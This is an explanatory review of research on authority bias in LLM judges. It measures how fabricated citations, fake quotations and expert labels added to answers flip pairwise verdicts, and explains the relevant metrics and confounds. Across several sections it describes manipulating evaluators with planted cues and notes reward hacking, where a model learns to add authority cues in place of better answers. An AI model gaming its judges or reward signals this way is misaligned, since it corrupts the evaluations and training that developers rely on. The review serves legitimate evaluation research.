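# Fabricated citations and claimed expertise as authority cues for LLM judges

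## What is an authority cue, and how is its effect on an LLM judge measured?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) used to grade answers, usually ones written by another language model. An authority cue is a sign of credibility, such as a book reference, a web address, or a statement that an expert wrote the answer. It is added to the answer without changing its content. A judge shows authority bias when its verdict changes because of a cue that carries no real evidence.

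In 2023 Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a test for chat assistants. They found that grades from OpenAI's GPT-4 matched human preferences well in aggregate, although the order and length of the answers also affected the grades (recounted in Yagubyan, *The Coin Flip Judge?*, 2026). LLM judges are used in two formats. In direct scoring, the judge reads one answer and returns a number, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Ye, Wang and colleagues chose pairwise comparison to test authority cues in CALM, a set of bias tests introduced in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024). They argued that a judge without a reference answer has difficulty scoring objectively because context easily affects the score. They instructed the judge to weigh criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, give a brief explanation, and end with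 the letter A or B.

Forced choice has its own weakness, because even a slight cue can change the verdict when a judge sees little difference between the answers. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, grade 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each, both by scoring the answers and by choosing between them. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges kept picking winners in the pairwise format.

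Researchers use LLM judges to rank models on public leaderboards and in papers, and developers use them in training, where the judge's verdicts serve as rewards that shape the model's behavior. Authority bias puts models in the wrong place in a ranking, but it could do more lasting damage in training, because a model might learn to add authority cues instead of improving its answers. This would be a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measurable stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself.

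### Two families of cue

The first family of authority cues appears in the answer itself. CALM uses three kinds of invented reference: a book, a web address and a quotation from a famous person. GPT-4-Turbo writes them from templates. The book template calls for a random surname, a year between 1990 and 2024, a title that fits the topic and a page number. One example cites page 143 of an invented 2018 book on algorithms by R. Patel to support the false statement that 3.11 is greater than 3.8. Other experimenters invent journal articles, or studies from a well-known university.

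The second family consists of statements about the answer. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) placed a short label after each answer that gave its supposed source as an expert, a human, an LLM or unknown. In a separate test, the labels described the writer as educated or uneducated. All the labels were fictitious, and the wording of the answers stayed the same. A cue can also be a claim that someone approved or rejected the answer. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge that could inspect a computer system graded a database migration. When the prompt included a false note that an "expert" had already screened the work and found fault, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived but still failed the run with a score of 0.70. Without the note, the score was 0.99.

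A judge could reasonably treat a reference differently from a label such as "written by an expert". A reader can look up the reference, but the label offers nothing to look up, so its value depends wholly on whether the person who attached it was honest.

### When a cue is evidence

Relying on a cue is often sensible. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, treat citations as a legitimate part of an answer's quality because a real and relevant source lets the reader verify the claim and gives some protection against statements that a model made up. They also note that in the two collections of scientific questions they studied, the human graders could open the cited papers but the LLM judges could not. A judge that sees only text has to rely on what it retains from training and on how plausible the reference looks.

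A shift toward an invented reference shows that the judge can be fooled, but calling this shift a "bias" does not mean that the judge would grade real answers better by ignoring references altogether. In ordinary use, answers with references may tend to be better. If they do, a judge with incomplete information makes a fair guess when it gives some credit for a reference. The same guess leads to errors in the experiment because the experimenter attaches references regardless of quality.

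A shift against the answer with the citation is no easier to interpret. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran CALM's tests in October 2026 with newly generated citations, some of them absurd. One has Nelson Mandela commenting in a 1994 interview on the last step in a nestling's life cycle. A judge that marks down an answer for such a quotation may be reasoning soundly, and Lukassen and colleagues concede that only a test with real citations could settle whether it is. Real sources can be irrelevant too. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), genuine references to academic papers and official documentation did not persuade GPT-4o-mini, which often called them unnecessary and gave that as the reason for a lower score.

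A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist, while an unsupported citation refers to a real work that does not say what the answer claims, as when an answer cites a real arithmetic textbook for the statement that 3.11 exceeds 3.8. A library catalogue search exposes the fabricated citation, but only someone who reads the textbook will catch the unsupported one. CALM and its 2026 rerun use only fabricated citations. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) comes closest to testing the two separately. It crossed true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in about 220,000 prompts, and found that real and fabricated citations both raised the rate at which seven models produced false statements. Those models were responding to claims rather than grading answers, so the result applies to judges only by analogy.

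### The basic experiment

The judge first compares two answers to a question. The experimenter then adds the cue to one answer, changing nothing else, and the judge compares them again. If the verdict differs, it has "flipped".

The simplest summary is the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the cue is in place. For n pairs of answers,

RR = (1/n) × (number of verdicts unchanged after adding the cue).

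A low RR alone does not convict the cue, because LLM judges also change their verdicts for no visible reason. Most of them generate text with some randomness, and even settings meant to remove it do not always succeed. Yagubyan's two judges departed from their own majority verdict in 13.6% of repeated runs on average, and in 56% of runs on the worst question. (The experiment also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so part of that figure reflects order.) For this reason Ye and colleagues also ran the identical comparison a second time, without any cue, and computed a consistency rate:

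CR = (1/n) × (number of verdicts unchanged in a plain rerun).

Subtracting RR from CR gives a rough measure of the flips that the cue causes beyond noise, which Lukassen and colleagues call the excess. Comparing judges by excess instead of RR can change the result considerably. When Lukassen and colleagues put a citation on the worse answer, GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) had the same excess, 12 verdicts in 100, although their RRs were 0.84 and 0.77. The newer judge looks clearly less robust by RR because it also changes more verdicts on a plain rerun.

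The measure is rough because noise can hide part of the effect. Suppose that a cue by itself would change a share q of the verdicts, and that chance changes a share r, where r = 1 − CR. With only two possible verdicts, one that both the cue and chance reverse ends up where it started, and the experimenter sees no flip. If the two act independently, then

CR − RR = q × (1 − 2r).

Suppose that chance flips 10% of verdicts (r = 0.10), the cue flips 20% (q = 0.20), and the two act independently. Out of 100 verdicts, the cue flips 20, and chance flips 2 of those back and 8 of the other 80. The experimenter counts 18 + 8 = 26 flips with the cue and 10 in the rerun, so the excess is 0.16, while the true effect is 0.20. Without assuming independence, but provided that chance flips verdicts as often with the cue as without it, the excess equals q − 2s, where s is the share of pairs on which both act.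 Apart from sampling error, the excess can therefore be smaller than the true effect but never larger.

Authority tests tend to be small, so their sampling error is not negligible. The 2026 rerun uses 150 questions with three citations each. Lukassen and colleagues therefore call the excess a bias only when its whole 95% confidence interval is above 5 verdicts in 100.

### Counting which way the verdicts move

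RR and the excess don't measure whether the cue helped the answer that carried it. Suppose two judges each compare 100 pairs of answers, and 20 of each judge's verdicts flip after the experimenter adds a citation to one answer in every pair. Those counts don't show whether the flips favored the answers with citations.

| Invented example | Flips toward the cited answer | Flips away from it | RR | Net change for the cited answer |
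|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 15 | 5 | 0.80 | +10 verdicts |
| Judge 2 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 0 |

RR is 80/100 = 0.80 for both judges. If a plain rerun changes 8 verdicts for each, CR is 0.92 and the excess is 0.12. Judge 1's preference for citations shows up only in the directional count, which is the number of flips toward the cited answer minus the number away from it. If flips in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur in about 4% of sets of 20 flips, so the evidence that Judge 1 favours citations is moderate. Judge 2's verdicts also change more with the citation than without it. It may reward references on some questions and penalize them on others, which a net count of zero would hide, so a good report gives both the excess and the directional count.

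In the 2026 rerun, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o both had an RR of 0.84 when a fabricated citation was attached to the worse answer, but their verdicts shifted in opposite directions. The share of verdicts going to the cited answer rose by 12 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and fell by 13 for GPT-4o. Per 100 comparisons, GPT-3.5 Turbo flipped roughly 14 verdicts toward the citation and 2 away from it, and GPT-4o did close to the reverse. All five LLM judges from 2026 in that test also picked the cited answer less often once the citation was added.

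Some studies use accuracy to show the direction of a cue's effect. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) attached statements of authority only to wrong answers and reported accuracy alongside RR. On one set of answer pairs, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an RR of 0.79, while its accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Because the cue was always on the wrong answer, the rise means that most changed verdicts moved away from the cued answer. Accuracy shows direction less well on the study's ten-option questions, because a verdict can move from one wrong option to another without changing accuracy.

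Studies of labels usually swap them between answers. Marioriyad and colleagues labelled the first answer as an expert's and the second as another kind of writer's, then exchanged the labels. Their text defines the "verdict shift rate" as the share of verdicts that change after the exchange, but their table captions describe a different quantity, the difference in how often the judge picks the first answer under the two arrangements. This difference shows which label the judge favours, but it can understate how many verdicts changed because opposite flips cancel out.

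### What else can move a verdict

Adding a cue usually changes the answer in other ways too. A citation, for example, makes it longer, and length has its own effect on verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a test that added harmless padding without any cue. The measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for a very small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. The direction of the effect also varies. In the 2026 rerun of CALM, padding the better answer lost it votes with all five newer judges but won it votes with GPT-3.5 Turbo. A citation might therefore count against an answer merely because it adds clutter. Inserting neutral text of equal length would control for this. Lukassen and colleagues used a similar control in their test of identity labels. Their control was a note that one assistant is a "software engineer", and it changed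 at most 2 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the newer judges. They ran no such control for citations. Hou and colleagues studied answers that already contained citations, and used a regression to estimate the influence of citations while holding length and unique content constant.

Answer order is the most familiar confound. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that swapping the positions of two answers flipped 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and 12 to 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. A before-and-after test keeps the order fixed, so order alone cannot cause a flip, but it can bias the verdict before the cue is added. If a judge always picks the first answer, adding a citation to that answer cannot make the judge pick it more often. CALM's released data always put the better answer first, which makes such a judge look accurate, so the 2026 rerun shuffled the positions.

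The effect of an authority cue is harder to separate from that of tone. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests authority by having Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrite wrong answers with fake citations and phrases such as "peer-reviewed consensus", and rewrite correct answers in a casual, hedged style. A judge that then prefers the wrong answer may be responding to the citation, the jargon, or the hesitant wording of the correct answer. Tone can affect verdicts even without a citation. When answers were rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the five newer judges in the 2026 rerun changed 29 to 38 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, although the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear. CALM avoids this problem by appending the citation in brackets and leaving every other word unchanged.

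An experiment needs to test the cue on both the better and the worse answer, because its placement can reverse the apparent effect. A judge that rewards citations is misled by one only when it is on the worse answer, and the opposite is true of a judge that penalizes them. For the median judge of 2026, Lukassen and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.67 without citations, 0.89 with a fabricated citation on the worse answer and 0.31 with one on the better answer. Testing only the worse answer would have suggested that fabricated citations improve judging.

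Finally, the size of an effect depends on how close the two answers are in quality. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had judges compare school texts that teachers had already ranked for readability, then swapped the order of each pair. GPT-5.4-mini kept 66% of its verdicts on the closest quarter of pairs and 96% on the most distant quarter. They explain this with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength θ and sets the probability that text i beats text j at 1/(1 + e^−(θi − θj)). The same model can be applied to citations. Suppose, for illustration, that a citation adds 0.5 to an answer's strength. If the two answers are otherwise equal, the cited one's chance of winning rises from 50% to 62%. If it trails by 3, its chance rises only from 5% to 8%. An equally susceptible judge would therefore look badly biased on a dataset of close pairs and nearly immune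 on one of distant pairs, so figures from different datasets are not directly comparable. Flips on close pairs do little harm to a ranking that averages over many comparisons, but when verdicts serve as rewards in training, each flip changes a reward.

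## How far do fabricated references move a verdict?

Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues tested invented references in early 2024, in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*. According to Lukassen and colleagues' summary, fake references swayed both LLM and human judges. Later that year, Ye and colleagues adopted the method for CALM and applied it to six widely used judges. Later experimenters have reused their questions and their way of fabricating references, so the oddities of the design still matter for judges in 2026.

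### CALM's six judges

Ye and colleagues collected 439 questions, on topics from programming to role play, from public preference datasets, which pair each question with a preferred and a rejected answer. The authority test uses 150 of these questions. A script appended one invented reference, in brackets, to the end of an answer. In the paper's examples, this is the worse answer. Each judge saw every pair with each of CALM's three kinds of reference. The "quotation" gives a famous name, a year and the topic of a supposed interview, but no quoted words.

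| Judge | RR | CR | CR − RR | RR, book | RR, quotation | RR, web address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.662 | 0.906 | 0.244 | 0.628 | 0.660 | 0.700 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.846 | 0.856 | 0.010 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.855 |
| GPT-4o | 0.787 | 0.925 | 0.138 | 0.800 | 0.747 | 0.813 |
| GLM-4 | 0.796 | 0.884 | 0.088 | 0.765 | 0.758 | 0.866 |
| Claude-3.5 Sonnet | 0.865 | 0.915 | 0.050 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.884 |
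| Qwen2-72B | 0.779 | 0.904 | 0.125 | 0.785 | 0.745 | 0.805 |

Adding a fabricated reference changed between 1 and 24 more verdicts per 100 than a plain rerun did, depending on the judge. The effect was by far the largest for ChatGPT, at 24 points, or about 30 after the previous section's correction for noise. GPT-4-Turbo changed 15% of its verdicts when a reference was added and 14% in a plain rerun, so RR without CR would overstate its bias.

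The subtraction is less precise than its three decimal places imply. Ye and colleagues give one CR for all the preference questions, alongside tests that use 439 questions and tests that use 150. If the CR comes from the full set, and the 150 authority questions include more close calls than the rest, part of each excess is ordinary noise. Sampling error adds a margin of roughly 5 to 7 points either way. The figures for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3.5 are therefore compatible with no effect. Those for ChatGPT, GPT-4o and Qwen2 are too large to be compatible with no effect, and GLM-4's is only just outside the margin.

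In another CALM test, Ye and colleagues measured distraction by telling the judge something irrelevant about one of the assistants, for example that it loves eating pasta. For GPT-4o, GLM-4, Claude-3.5 and Qwen2, the RR with this remark was within 2 points of the RR with a fake reference. GPT-4-Turbo changed its verdicts much less often with the reference (RR 0.846) than with the remark (0.729). Only ChatGPT was noticeably more affected by the reference, with an RR 5 points lower. The comparison is imperfect because the remark goes into the judge's instructions, while the reference goes into the answer. Still, CALM gives little reason to think that the scholarly look of the reference is what sways most of these judges, and any irrelevant text might have about the same effect.

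RR also doesn't show which answer gained. Ye and colleagues illustrate authority bias with a question about whether extreme poverty has risen or fallen. One answer explains the decline and why many people don't notice it. The other cites World Bank figures showing that the share of people below the poverty line fell from 36.2% in 1990 to 9.2% in 2017. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the first answer, then switched to the second after a fake web address was added to it. Ye and colleagues write that the judge cited the fake reference as its justification. In the justification they print, however, the judge praises the answer for "citing specific statistics from the World Bank", which were there before the address was added, and doesn't mention the address. The example may well show authority bias, but this judge also reversed 9% of its verdicts when rerun with nothing changed, and many readers would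 have preferred the second answer from the start.

The October 2026 rerun by Lukassen and colleagues retested two of CALM's judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. GPT-4o's excess was 12 points, close to CALM's 14. GPT-3.5 Turbo's RR rose from 0.66 in CALM to 0.84 in the rerun. With the CR of 0.96 that Lukassen and colleagues measured across all the preference questions, its excess is about 12 points, half of CALM's figure.

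CALM's largest figure held up worst in the rerun, though the order of the answers may explain part of that drop. In CALM's data, the worse answer always comes second when it carries the reference, whereas the rerun shuffled the order. ChatGPT reversed 43% of its verdicts in CALM when the two answers swapped places. If it favored the first answer, a reference on the second could change many verdicts. In the rerun, half of the references were on the first answer, which ChatGPT would already tend to choose, so fewer verdicts could change. The rerun also used newly generated references, so how much of the drop comes from the order is unknown.

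### Web addresses, books and quotations

Web addresses disturbed the verdicts least for all six of CALM's judges. Their average RR was 0.82, against 0.78 for books and 0.77 for quotations. Most of the gap between web addresses and books comes from GLM-4, where it is 15 questions out of 150, and ChatGPT, where it is 11. For the other four judges it is two to four questions, which is well within chance. The agreement among the judges is better evidence than any single gap. If format made no difference and the judges were independent, there would be a 1 in 729 chance of web addresses coming first for all six. The judges all saw the same questions, so they are not independent, but web addresses probably do disturb verdicts least.

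Ye and colleagues suggest two reasons, that web addresses are concise and that models are familiar with them. Brevity cannot explain the whole ranking. Quotations disturbed the verdicts most on average, yet the quotation template, filled in for the poverty question with Nelson Mandela's name, comes to about 70 characters, while the web address for that question has 81. Brevity could still explain the gap between web addresses and books, since the reference to the invented algorithms book by R. Patel has 106 characters.

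Familiarity is harder to test. A judge that has seen millions of web addresses might ignore them or trust them more. Book citations and attributed quotations are not rare in training text either. Ye and colleagues did not vary familiarity, for instance by comparing addresses on well-known and obscure sites. Khurana and colleagues tried something similar with models that respond to claims. They sorted 480 academic venues into four tiers of prestige and found that the tier made almost no difference to how often the models produced false statements. If judges behave the same way, the fame of the supposed source matters little.

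The formats may also disturb different judges for opposite reasons. In the rerun, GPT-3.5 Turbo moved toward answers with references and GPT-4o moved away from them. In CALM, the book, which is the most scholarly of the three formats, disturbed ChatGPT most. The quotation disturbed GPT-4o most, and it is the format most likely to be absurd, because the template calls for a very famous politician or scientist whatever the question is about. This pattern would make sense if ChatGPT rewards references that look credible and GPT-4o penalizes those that don't. This is a guess from two judges, and the gaps between books and quotations are only five and eight questions. Counting how many verdicts moved in each direction for each format would show whether it is right.

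### References that halved a score

*Style Outweighs Substance* tests whether a developer could exploit authority bias to raise a model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular benchmark, by stuffing the model's answers with references. For each of the benchmark's 500 questions, a judge compares the model's answer with a baseline model's answer on a five-point scale from much better to much worse. The benchmark converts these judgments into a win rate. The test used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and started from a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned on a public instruction dataset.

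They tried two methods. In the first, they sorted the benchmark's 250 question categories into 11 broad subjects, collected genuine references for each subject, and added them to the end of every answer. These references suited the subject but not always the answer. In the second, they took GPT-4's answers to the same questions, picked five to seven references to fit each answer, and spread them through the text being tested in a formal citation style. They hoped the judge would be less likely to dismiss these references as irrelevant.

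The first method lowered the score by 49% and the second by 48%. Elsewhere in *Style Outweighs Substance*, reversing one important fact in every answer lowered the score from the same judge by only 13%, while a sarcastic rewrite lowered it by 96%. Those tests used another model's answers, so the comparison is loose, but GPT-4o-mini seems to have penalized references more than factual errors.

The appendix that reports these results calls LLM judges "robust" to such tricks. That is accurate if the concern is cheating, since nobody would gain by adding the references. But CALM defines robustness as an unchanged verdict, and a judge whose scores halve when references appear is far from robust by that definition.

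Several differences between the two studies could explain their different results, and the quantity of references is one of the likelier ones. CALM adds one short reference, while the second method added five to seven full ones, which a reader who had asked for help with a chatbot might also find a nuisance. The second study's use of real references is a less likely cause, because a judge that rewards sources should reward real ones at least as much as invented ones, unless they are off topic. Placement does not explain the difference, since CALM's script also put its reference at the end of the answer, and spreading the references through the text made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini.

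The judges were also following different instructions. CALM has its judge assess helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and disregard length. A judge can mistake a reference for depth or detail. Under the standard Arena-Hard-Auto instructions, the judge has to consider whether the answer is concise, defined as "not verbose or excessive". In a modified version written for *Style Outweighs Substance*, the judge is also told that short answers typically score higher. Under either version, a judge that objects to a string of unnecessary references is following its instructions.

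The two studies contradict each other only if every flip in CALM is taken as favoring the answer with the reference. Ye and colleagues describe authority bias as a preference for answers with citations, but their RR does not show the direction of a flip. In the 2026 rerun, verdicts from GPT-4o, the closest relative of GPT-4o-mini in CALM, shifted against answers with references even under CALM's instructions. A penalty of that kind would produce both a low RR in CALM and a lower score on Arena-Hard-Auto. The real contrast is with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose verdicts shifted toward answers with references. Ye and colleagues published no directional count for GPT-4-Turbo, GLM-4, Claude-3.5 or Qwen2, so the verdicts of those four could have shifted in either direction.

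### Judges of 2026

Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, ran CALM's authority test on six judges in November 2026. Three are diffusion models, which fill in and revise whole blocks of text at once instead of writing one word after another. The other three, Claude Haiku 4.5, Nemotron-3-Super and Gemma 4 26B, are conventional. All six except Claude Haiku 4.5 came out in 2026. Their average RR was 0.71, compared with 0.79 for CALM's original six judges. The diffusion models were somewhat more robust, averaging 8 points higher than the conventional judges.

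When a verdict changed, it moved away from the answer with the fake reference in 89% of cases, which is about 26 flips against the reference and 3 in its favor per 100 comparisons. Some of these flips are noise. Averaged over all nine of the study's tests, the six judges repeated 91% of their verdicts in a plain rerun, and they were less consistent on open-ended questions like those in the authority test. The flips beyond noise therefore probably amount to a little under 20 points. In CALM's 2024 results, an irrelevant remark changed verdicts as much as a reference did. That was no longer true in this study, where every cue except references and emotional tone left the RR at 0.82 or higher.

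*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports almost the same figure. Fake citations changed about 30% of the verdicts of every judge that writes text (RRs from 0.69 to 0.73), including Anthropic's Opus even when it reasoned before answering. These raw changes again include some noise.

The rerun by Lukassen and colleagues allows a better estimate of the size of the penalty, because it put the reference on each answer in turn. Its judges of 2026 were two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, along with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. As the previous section reported, their median accuracy was 0.67 without references, 0.89 with one on the worse answer and 0.31 with one on the better answer. The second change looks much larger than the first, 36 points against 22, but the better answer also had more verdicts to lose. Odds remove that difference:

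- without a reference, the better answer's odds of winning are 0.67/0.33, or about 2 to 1
- with a reference on the worse answer they are 0.89/0.11, or about 8 to 1
- with a reference on the better answer they are 0.31/0.69, or about 0.45 to 1.

The fabricated reference therefore divides an answer's odds of winning by about 4 in one case and about 4.5 in the other. In the Bradley–Terry model, this is a loss of 1.4 to 1.5 in strength. These figures are rough because the calculation treats medians over five judges as if they came from a single judge. But the two cases agree well, which suggests that these judges penalize a fabricated reference about equally in good and bad answers.

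Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, mostly language models modified to return a probability for each option instead of writing text. These models penalized references too, though less. Median accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.81 when the reference was on the worse answer and fell to 0.41 when it was on the better one, so adding a reference divided the odds that an answer was chosen by between 2 and 3. Probabilities also reveal effects too small to change a verdict. In the authority test, the median model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of the prompts, about as often as it changed the verdict. If a developer used such probabilities as training rewards, all of those shifts would affect the rewards, including the ones that left the verdict unchanged.

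Most cues mainly changed verdicts that were already close. The decision models reversed 30% of the verdicts to which they had given a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The two exceptions were emotional tone and a reference on the better answer, which reversed even confident verdicts. Dividing the odds by 2.8, the larger of the two average penalties for a reference in these models, would lower an answer's chance of winning from 90% to 76% and still favor it, so some references must do far more harm than the average one.

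The references may be part of the reason. Across all the tests, the prompts that misled the decision models were largely the same ones that misled the LLM judges of 2026, with a correlation of 0.95. Some of the invented references are plausible and others are ridiculous, so a few especially bad ones might flip nearly every judge's verdict against an answer. Lukassen and colleagues did not rate the references for plausibility, but doing so and then comparing the flips would be an easy way to test this.

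Suspicion is another possible explanation. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, judges often became more accurate when they were shown text that tries to influence the evaluator. A planted note to the evaluator raised the accuracy of Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because Haiku treated the note as evidence against the answer. A judge might treat an irrelevant reference in brackets as the same sort of manipulation.

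Khurana and colleagues observed something like suspicion in models that were not acting as judges. When false claims came with fabricated citations, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B produced fewer false statements, by 6.5 points for Claude and about 14 for Llama. But when true claims came with fabricated citations, all seven models produced more false statements, by 15 points for Claude and 22 for Llama. The models seem to have doubted the claim because they doubted its citation, whether or not the claim was true. The 2026 judges do much the same when they mark down the better answer because it contains a bad reference.

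### Wrong answers rewritten as scholarship

All the tests so far added references to a finished answer. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) works them into the text of the answer. It uses 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. The wrong answers contain fake citations and scholarly jargon, while the correct ones are casual and hedged. One wrong answer cites a 2021 paper by Sokolov and colleagues for the claim that phones die if charged past 100%. The judges have to choose the correct answer without explaining their choice.

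A second test in the study provides a rough comparison. It draws questions from the same collection and makes the wrong answer sound certain and the correct one unsure, but adds no citations.

| Judge | Correct verdicts, citations and jargon | Correct verdicts, confident tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 92.8% |

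With two options, Gemma did no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the three, chose the wrong answer 106 times in 500. The study does not report accuracy on the unaltered answers, and the judges would presumably have made some of these errors anyway, so the figures do not measure shifts and cannot be compared with CALM's excess. The high scores in the second column suggest that the judges could answer most questions of this kind and that they usually choose a hesitant correct answer over a confident wrong one.

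The gap between the columns is 20 points for Claude, 21 for gpt-oss-120b and 42 for Gemma. Citations may not explain the whole gap, because the two tests differ in other ways. The wrong answers with citations are two to four sentences long, while the confident ones are a single sentence. The cited answers also contain jargon, such as "empirically validated", which could impress a judge without any source. And the correct answers in the first test are casual as well as unsure. Testing the cited answers with the citations removed and the jargon left in would show how much the citations contribute.

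Some of the 106 errors may not be errors of deference. One question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper in the medical journal *The Lancet* confirmed between vaccination and autism. The correct answer was a hesitant statement that there is no link, and the wrong one was that Wakefield documented a link in a 1998 *Lancet* paper. A judge that picks the wrong answer may have read the question literally, as asking what the paper claimed. The study also counts this example as invented authority, although the paper was real and the journal later retracted it.

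Both this study and CALM, by Casu and colleagues, tested Gemma 4 26B, and their results seem to conflict. In CALM, fake references made Gemma and the other judges on the panel less likely to choose an answer. In this study, Gemma chose the answer with the fake reference about half the time, on questions where it would probably have done far better without one. Adding a warning about authority bias to the prompt raised its accuracy to 74.8%, so a lack of knowledge does not explain all its mistakes.

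The most likely explanation is how the reference enters the answer. In CALM's test, it appears in brackets at the end of a text that made sense without it, often with no clear connection to it. A judge comparing two helpful answers can easily treat the reference as clutter. In the TruthfulQA test, the reference is part of the claim and offers a reason to believe it, and the judge only has to decide which claim is true. The competing answer has also lost any authority it had. Any of these differences could reverse the effect, and no study has yet varied them one at a time on the same judge.

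Gemma may also be more susceptible to fabricated citations than other models. In Khurana and colleagues' experiment, adding them to false claims made both Gemma models tested produce more false statements, while Claude Haiku 4.5 produced fewer. The increase was under 5 points, much too small to explain a gap of 42, and neither Gemma model was the 26B version. But the results are consistent with the ranking in the table, where Gemma did worst and Claude did best.

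## Do reasoning models resist, and does the kind of question matter?

TruthfulQA's questions have correct answers, whereas CALM's authority test uses questions on which people preferred one answer to another. This might help explain why judges were swayed by citations in one test and penalized them in the other. In April 2025, Wang and colleagues tried both kinds of question on the same judges. They also tested whether reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, resist authority better than ordinary models.

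### Five judges and eight sets of questions

Four of the five judges form two pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary one. DeepSeek-R1 is paired with DeepSeek-V3, from the same family. R1-70B, a smaller reasoning model made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on R1's output, is paired with Llama 3.3. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, has no reasoning counterpart.

Half of the material comes from four of CALM's five preference datasets, and half from MMLU-Pro exam questions in math, chemistry, history and psychology, which have ten options each. The appendix lists 100 items for each of the eight sets. Each judge evaluated the items three times, and the published figures are averages. The authority cue always supported a wrong answer. On the exam questions, accuracy changed as follows.

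| Judge | Math | Chemistry | History | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.94 → 0.91 | 0.91 → 0.78 | 0.69 → 0.52 | 0.82 → 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 → 0.33 | 0.51 → 0.20 | 0.67 → 0.49 | 0.78 → 0.66 |
| R1-70B (reasoning) | 0.57 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.38 | 0.61 → 0.29 | 0.71 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.41 → 0.29 | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.69 → 0.52 | 0.76 → 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 → 0.43 | 0.53 → 0.38 | 0.74 → 0.75 | 0.80 → 0.78 |
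| Average | 0.61 → 0.47 | 0.55 → 0.39 | 0.68 → 0.51 | 0.77 → 0.66 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 14 points in math, 16 in chemistry, 17 in history and 11 in psychology. On the preference data, it barely changed except on Emerton-DPO, where it rose by 8 points. It rose by 2 on Orca-DPO and fell by 1 on both Py-DPO and Truthy-DPO.

The drops in accuracy on factual questions look real, although each set has only 100 questions and the change in a single judge's accuracy therefore has a margin of error of up to about 15 points either way. The study tested four biases and reported the judges' accuracy without any cue separately for each one. In all four subjects, average accuracy with the authority cue is lower than all four averages without a cue, though in psychology only by a point.

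### Where reasoning helped

With a cue added, R1 lost far fewer points than V3 in math (3 against 27) and chemistry (13 against 31), but the two lost about the same in history (17 and 18) and psychology (12 each). R1's advantage appears only in the two subjects where reasoning had already made it a much better judge. Without a cue, it led V3 by 34 points in math and 40 in chemistry, but by only 2 in history and 4 in psychology. Longer reasoning can help a judge work out a math problem from the information in the question, but it can't supply a fact the judge doesn't know, such as what followed a historical reform.

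Measuring the drop in accuracy in percentage points can make a weak judge look more resistant than it is, because it has fewer correct verdicts to lose. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by counting only verdicts that were right before the cue, so errors the judge was already making aren't counted as bias. Wang and colleagues did not publish verdicts for each question, so for their models this measure can only be estimated, by dividing the net loss by the number of correct verdicts before the cue. In math, R1's net loss was 3% of its correct verdicts and V3's was 45%. The losses were 25% and 27% in history and 15% for both models in psychology, which is the same pattern as in percentage points.

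R1 need not be any more sceptical of experts than V3 to produce these results. Suppose a judge gives its own answer a probability p and treats the other nine options as equally likely. It then reads that a professor favors one of those nine. If it expects professors to be right with probability a, and their mistakes to fall evenly on the wrong options, the odds of its own answer against the professor's become

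p(1 − a) : (1 − p)a.

A judge should keep its own answer only if its confidence in that answer, p, is greater than the accuracy it expects of professors, a. If a = 0.8, a judge that was 55% sure should favor the professor's answer by about 3 to 1, while one that was 95% sure should favor its own by almost 5 to 1. Both judges trust professors equally and reason correctly. The professors in the experiment are always wrong, so trusting them can only lower a judge's accuracy.

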